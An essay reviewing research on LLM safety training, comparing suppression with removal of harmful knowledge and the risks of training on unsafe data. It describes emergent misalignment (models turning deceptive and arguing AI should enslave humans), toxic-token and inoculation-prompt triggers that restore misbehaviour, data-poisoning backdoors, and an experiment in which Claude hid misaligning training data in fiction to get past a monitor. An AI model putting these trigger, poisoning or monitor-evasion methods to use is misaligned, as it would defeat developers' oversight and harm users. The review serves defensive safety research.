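In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2024) make the most confident case that suppressing harmful behaviour is enough. They trained Falcon 11B, an open model, with several preference methods, and the share of responses that a safety classifier accepted rose from 57.64% to 99.90%. They conclude that such methods can be enough to make models safe and robust, although their models became worse at mathematics.

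A high score on one classifier is weak evidence that suppression is enough. A better argument is that a model's outputs can hurt people, while unused knowledge in its weights can't. A company that runs a model on its own servers controls later training, can retest the model after every change and can add other safeguards. Guan and colleagues tested one such safeguard on the larger Qwen model after harmless fine-tuning had weakened its safety. They monitored the model's internal activations and blocked responses that looked harmful. The average attack success rate fell from 50% to 4.2%, with a small rise in over-refusal.

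Knowledge of harm also helps prevent it. A model can warn an owner whose dog has swallowed a sleeping tablet only if it has learned that these tablets are dangerous to dogs. The monitor similarly depends on this kind of knowledge, because it uses signs of harm in the model's activations.

The argument for removing harmful behaviour is that suppression has to hold under conditions nobody has tested. In the experiments above, suppression weakened after training on ordinary instructions or mathematics, and when researchers disabled a few neurons. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't retest, monitor or recall every modified copy. Removal would avoid this problem because a model can't accidentally recover knowledge it doesn't have. Lee and colleagues therefore ask whether training could eliminate the parts of a network that produce harmful text, instead of only teaching the model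 to avoid using them.

Removing knowledge after training is difficult, so some researchers intervene earlier, for example by leaving harmful material out of the training data. Anthropic has studied a compromise in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), which confines knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses to separate modules of the model. A developer can switch a module off for most users and leave it on for those with a good reason to use it.

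Removal suits some harms better than others. Specialised knowledge, such as how to make a particular weapon, has so few everyday uses that most users would never notice its absence. But the advice about the sleeping tablet combines ordinary facts about sedatives, dogs and sleep. A developer couldn't remove all of those without making the model useless to a vet, so harms of this kind require some form of suppression.

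## Risks of training on unsafe content

Before training can penalise the unsafe answer about the sleeping tablet, a person or a model has to write that answer and a developer has to store it. The training program then has to lower the answer's probability. Each step carries risks that training only on good answers does not. Most of the evidence on harmful training data comes from models that learned to imitate it, so that evidence applies better to some parts of a penalising method than to others.

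### Leakage from the toxic token

Adversarial DPO first makes the model more toxic by fine-tuning it on toxic dialogues. A control token is meant to confine the toxic replies to prompts that contain it, but Kim and Lee's model also gave toxic replies to 13.3% of adversarial prompts without the token, compared with 4.7% for the model tuned without those dialogues. In everyday conversation, there was almost no difference between the two models.

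The choice of data may explain this pattern. All the toxic dialogues came from Bot Adversarial Dialogue, and all the ordinary ones came from Anthropic's collection. The toxic examples therefore had two distinguishing features, the token and a style of conversation in which a person goads a chatbot. Nothing in the training data showed which feature mattered, and the adversarial test has the same style of conversation. Kim and Lee could perhaps have reduced the leak by adding, without the token, dialogues from Bot Adversarial Dialogue in which crowdworkers had already labelled the bot's replies as safe.

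Preference training later brought the toxicity back down, but the token is a more lasting problem. The policy's input never includes the token during preference training, so the loss only lowers the probability of toxic replies to prompts without it. This may weaken the toxic mode indirectly, but Kim and Lee don't report how the finished model replies when the token is present. They acknowledge that users might activate the toxic mode by accident or exploit it on purpose, and they advise thorough monitoring before release and strict control of the model's use. A company that runs the model on its own servers can block the token's exact text, but it can't stop people from using the token once the weights are public.

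A developer doesn't need to keep the switch that turns on toxic replies. They could train a separate LoRA adapter on the toxic replies, save the toxic model's samples and its log-probabilities for the training responses, and delete the adapter before preference training starts. The loss uses nothing else from the toxic model, and because that model is frozen, the saved values stay correct throughout training.

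### Emergent misalignment

Kim and Lee's leak consisted of toxic replies to prompts much like those in the toxic dialogues. Harmful training text can also have much wider effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. On tasks unrelated to programming, the model then gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour beyond a narrow harmful training set *emergent misalignment*.

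Other kinds of harmful text have the same effect. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that researchers at Imperial College London found higher rates of emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports than after fine-tuning on insecure code. Advice to drug a dog is closer to these examples than to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) also reports the effect in reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning.

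One explanation is that harmful answers change the character the model plays. In a control experiment that supports this, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, add that a general tendency to misbehave fits the training data with a lower loss than a narrow one and is more robust to disturbance. A model can still learn the narrow tendency if the training loss includes a KL term.

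In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that training changes the model's character. They measured how close each test prompt was to the centre of the training data in the base model's internal representation. Closer prompts drew more malicious answers from the trained model, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness over 12 combinations of model and data. They also found no general direction for misalignment that carried over from one model to another. If they are right, developers should first check for damage on prompts that resemble the unsafe data, which is where Kim and Lee's fine-tuned model was toxic.

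### Why a penalty differs from imitation

These experiments all made harmful text more likely, by imitation or by reward, whereas a penalty reverses the gradient. Suppose a small training step of size η uses the unsafe response y_u to prompt x. The log-probability of another response y′, to another prompt x′, then changes by approximately

+η × ∇ log π(y′|x′) · ∇ log π(y_u|x) if the model imitates y_u

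−η × ∇ log π(y′|x′) · ∇ log π(y_u|x) if training penalises y_u

If one step of imitating the sleeping-tablet answer raised the log-probability of a rat-poison answer by 0.3, one step of penalising the sleeping-tablet answer from the same starting point would lower it by about 0.3. So if imitating one harmful answer makes others more likely, penalising it should at first make them less likely. This fits Guan and colleagues' finding that DPO on one kind of harm also made models safer on others.

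The symmetry does not hold over many steps, because imitation moves probability towards a specific response, while a penalty moves it towards whatever is already likely. The second formula also applies to good responses. If a refusal's gradient points the same way as the unsafe response's, penalising the unsafe response also makes the refusal less likely, which is one way that safety training can make refusals rarer. None of these studies tested for emergent misalignment after training that only penalised harmful text, so the argument that a penalty avoids it remains theoretical.

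Few methods only penalise unsafe responses, though. Kim and Lee first train the model to imitate toxic dialogues. Ren and Sutherland's remedy for squeezing fine-tunes the model on rejected responses before DPO. Ordinary DPO pushes up the probability of the chosen response even when both responses are unsafe. Emergent misalignment is a real possibility in all three cases. Kim and Lee would probably have missed it, because they measured only toxicity, evasiveness and coherence, and a model that had become politely deceptive could do well on all three measures.

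### Inoculation prompting

Kim and Lee's token marks a toxic reply as belonging to a special context. *Inoculation prompting* applies the same idea in plain language to stop bad behaviour from spreading. It is therefore the closest available test of whether a label can limit the effects of unsafe text that a model imitates.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, add an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to each training prompt and leave the response unchanged. After fine-tuning, they test the model without the instruction. For one of their four experiments, they selected 24,000 replies from a Reddit debating forum that were both persuasive and toxic. The training prompts asked for replies such as "a very mean and disrespectful response". Four of the five instructions they tried made the model's replies less harassing than those from the comparison method,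 which only adds a request for good behaviour at test time. The replies also became slightly more persuasive. The fifth instruction, to write something that would trigger a moderation tool, did not work.

The method probably works because the instruction leaves the model less to learn. Fine-tuning pushes up a token of probability p with strength 1 − p, so an insult with a probability of 0.05 after the plain prompt gets a push of 0.95. If an instruction to be mean has already raised that probability to 0.8, the push is only 0.2. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the base model didn't follow the instructions at all, so the researchers couldn't use this rule to choose an instruction.

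A newly invented token has no such effect at first, because it means nothing to the model. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to give one a meaning before fine-tuning. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents describing AI systems that misbehave only in a quarantine mode, identified by a new token. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and tested it without the token.

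The model gave risky advice 21% of the time and averaged 17% on six broader tests of misalignment. A model trained with the same tag but without those documents had rates of 49% and 41%, and the tag gave it no protection. Kim and Lee's token may fall between these two cases, since "toxic" is an English word that describes the behaviour it labels. Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice more than the invented token did and worked about as well on the broader tests.

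#### Bringing the behaviour back

Behaviour from the quarantine mode also appeared without the token when O'Brien and colleagues used an ordinary English word to tell the finished model that it was in a certain mode.

| Mode named in the system prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

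Before the model learned to give risky advice, each of the four prompts produced a misbehaviour rate of 0% or 2%. The word "quarantine" alone brought back about as much misbehaviour as the researchers saw in the model without the special documents. Blocking the exact token would not have prevented this.

Inoculation prompts in plain language have the same weakness. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code with a prompt describing the assistant as malicious and evil. The models behaved well by default. However, the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back, and even "You write secure code" did so to some degree.

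*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which the training set included 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as those 90. When the training prompts included the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time. But when the researchers used that instruction at test time, the rate was close to 100%. Telling the models *never* to adopt unexpected characters also led them to identify as Hitler in many cases.

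Inoculation makes some models easier to misuse, but not all. In the Reddit experiment, the inoculated model was less harassing than the uninoculated one even when a user asked for a mean reply. Wichers and colleagues tested six models, and two became more willing to follow instructions that asked for the bad behaviour. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, and early experiments suggested that the protection weakens with longer training.

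Kim and Lee use their token to produce toxic replies on demand. A label that only partly confines the behaviour is good enough for that, but much less suitable as a safety barrier in a released model. None of the inoculation studies followed the labelled training with a penalty on the same behaviour, as Adversarial DPO does, so they don't show how much of the label's control over the behaviour would remain after such a penalty.

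### A reversed sign

A programming mistake can turn a penalty into a reward. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe such an accident at OpenAI. They were training a language model to continue text in ways that people rated highly, and had told the raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text. A change to the code introduced a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep while it trained and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

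Unlike the studies of emergent misalignment, this accident involved text that training was supposed to discourage. It happened in reinforcement learning with a reward model, but the losses in this field are just as vulnerable to a sign error. Gradient ascent minimises log π(y_u|x), and ordinary fine-tuning on the same unsafe response minimises −log π(y_u|x). A single sign error would therefore turn a safety method into the set-up that produces emergent misalignment. A programmer who copied the final formula from the appendix to the Adversarial DPO paper would make this kind of error.

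The training curve would not reveal the mistake, because the program would be minimising the wrong loss and that loss would fall as usual. Checking the log-probabilities of a few dozen unsafe responses would reveal it within the first steps, since they should go down in a correct run. Reading some of the model's replies during training would also reveal it.

### Poisoned data

An attacker may also poison the data on purpose, by adding examples that teach the model a hidden behaviour, often one that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. This combination of trigger and behaviour is called a *backdoor*. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a large amount of clean data can strengthen the poison's effect instead of diluting it.

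In their main experiment, the researchers told one copy of Qwen3-8B to always answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data, the second copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

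Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the poisoned examples combine two features, the number task and the name. Training finds it easier to link German with the task, so nothing unusual happens in an ordinary chat. The clean examples contain the task without the German teacher's influence, which leaves the name as the only explanation. They express this in a simple regression model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

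L is the share of the behaviour that the model shows when the trigger is present. The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are n_p and n_c, and q measures how closely the two kinds match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to change, through training, what the model links to the task and to the name, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean lists raises L to 0.76. With only 100 poisoned lists, L stays below 0.07 however much clean data there is, in line with their finding that a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned examples.

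In a second experiment, closer to safety training, Clarke and colleagues labelled examples of an assistant gaming the criteria for a task with an inoculation prompt. Under that prompt, a model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When 80% of the examples were the model's own clean answers with an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary one.

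Kim and Lee's fine-tuning data have the same structure, with labelled toxic dialogues and unlabelled clean ones. Adding safe replies from Bot Adversarial Dialogue would make the two kinds match better. That could reduce the leak, but by the same logic it would make the token trigger toxic replies more reliably. This is another reason to keep the toxic replies in a separate adapter.

Clarke and colleagues trained their models to imitate every example, clean or poisoned, so their results are not direct evidence about penalised examples. The nearest evidence they cite for preference data is an earlier study by Rando and Tramèr, who found that poisoning less than about 5% of the comparisons did not create a backdoor that worked whatever the request. An attacker would need considerable access to alter 5% of a preference dataset, but a developer who downloads a public dataset may not know who contributed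 to it.

### Harmful data that passes screening

Developers commonly screen training data for harmful content. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this defence at Anthropic in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, and to get the data past a monitor similar to those the company uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor without limit, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately set up the test to favour Claude, and the monitor is only one of several defences at the company.

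This experiment also concerns fine-tuning data, which the model learns to reproduce. In a preference dataset, the equivalent risk is that a story passes the screen as harmless and becomes the chosen response. Training will then make the model more likely to write such stories.

The responses that training penalises are meant to be harmful, so a developer has to exempt them from any filter that removes harmful text. An attacker who wanted to weaken a model's refusals could hide ordinary refusals among them. A filter for harmful content would not flag these refusals, and training would make them less likely. A developer can defend against this by also using the classifier to check that every response labelled unsafe really is unsafe. Kim and Lee skip this check, so they would miss mislabelled responses whether an attacker planted them or they got in by mistake.

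### Storing and reading the collection

Someone who wants a harmful model can also use a collection of unsafe responses as training data. If each prompt comes with a safe and an unsafe answer, an attacker only has to swap the "preferred" and "rejected" labels. A small extract may be enough, since training on 90 examples gave GPT-4.1 the Hitler persona.

The danger depends on what the responses contain. The replies in Bot Adversarial Dialogue are mostly offensive remarks by chatbots from 2020, and leaking them would not give anyone a new ability. A current model's detailed, correct instructions for a harmful task could be dangerous even if nobody trained on them. A method that relies on strong, realistic negatives therefore produces a more dangerous dataset than one that uses insults.

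Someone also has to read the material. PKU-SafeRLHF used more than 28 annotators. Kim and Lee's generated replies needed no human labels, but the graduate students who checked GPT-4's judgements still had to read a sample of the models' answers. They received $23 each for up to three hours' work. Automatic labelling reduces this burden, but leaving replies unread leads to errors.

### Leaving harmful material out

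A developer can avoid some of these risks by removing harmful material from the training data, because no token or prompt can then make the model produce what it never learned. But Kim and Lee note that filtering takes a lot of computation, becomes harder as pre-training collections grow, and has to be balanced against the model's performance. O'Brien and colleagues add that developers can't always identify the harmful parts of mixed data, and that removing those parts may make the model lose useful abilities.

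Some toxic text may be useful in pre-training. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that including more of it can make toxicity less entangled with the model's other features. If so, a later penalty on toxicity might do less damage to the rest of the model's behaviour.

Removing unsafe training data also solves a different problem from penalising unsafe responses. Removal limits what a model knows, whereas Kim and Lee wanted to change what their model says to a provocative user. Deleting every insult from the training data would not teach a model how to respond to one. A developer could do both, removing specialised instructions for serious crimes and penalising milder harms such as insults or bad advice about pets.

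### Safeguards

A model can pass a standard safety test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on data that was 20% insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test, but 22.3% of the time when it was instructed in the system prompt to format its answers as Python strings.

A tester could ask a model trained with Kim and Lee's method about the neighbour's dog in four ways: plainly, with the toxic token, with the word "toxic" elsewhere in the prompt, and after several turns of goading like that in Bot Adversarial Dialogue. A difference between the first answer and the others would show that the added wording or goading can trigger different behaviour, which an average over ordinary prompts would hide.

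Further training on good answers helps, but it doesn't replace these tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test, but it still gave them 0.41% of the time with the Python prompt.

A prompt used while training on harmful examples seems less likely to trigger misalignment later if the model might have written those examples itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When the same prompt appeared at test time, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had been trained on its own false answers, and 21.6% if it had been trained on another model's. Using the model's own answers also reduced misalignment in a DeepSeek model, but not in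 Qwen3-32B. Kim and Lee's toxic dialogues came from much older chatbots, which these results suggest is riskier than using examples the trained model might have written.

Developers should also test the whole training mixture, since Clarke and colleagues' poisoned examples looked almost harmless until they were mixed with clean data. Clarke and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, removing templates and tags that reveal which model wrote each example, so that these can't become triggers. If a model becomes more willing to follow harmful instructions after inoculation, Wichers and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the model refuses such requests. If a method needs unsafe text as a target at some stage, Soligo and colleagues' result suggests adding a KL term at that stage to help keep what the model learns narrow.
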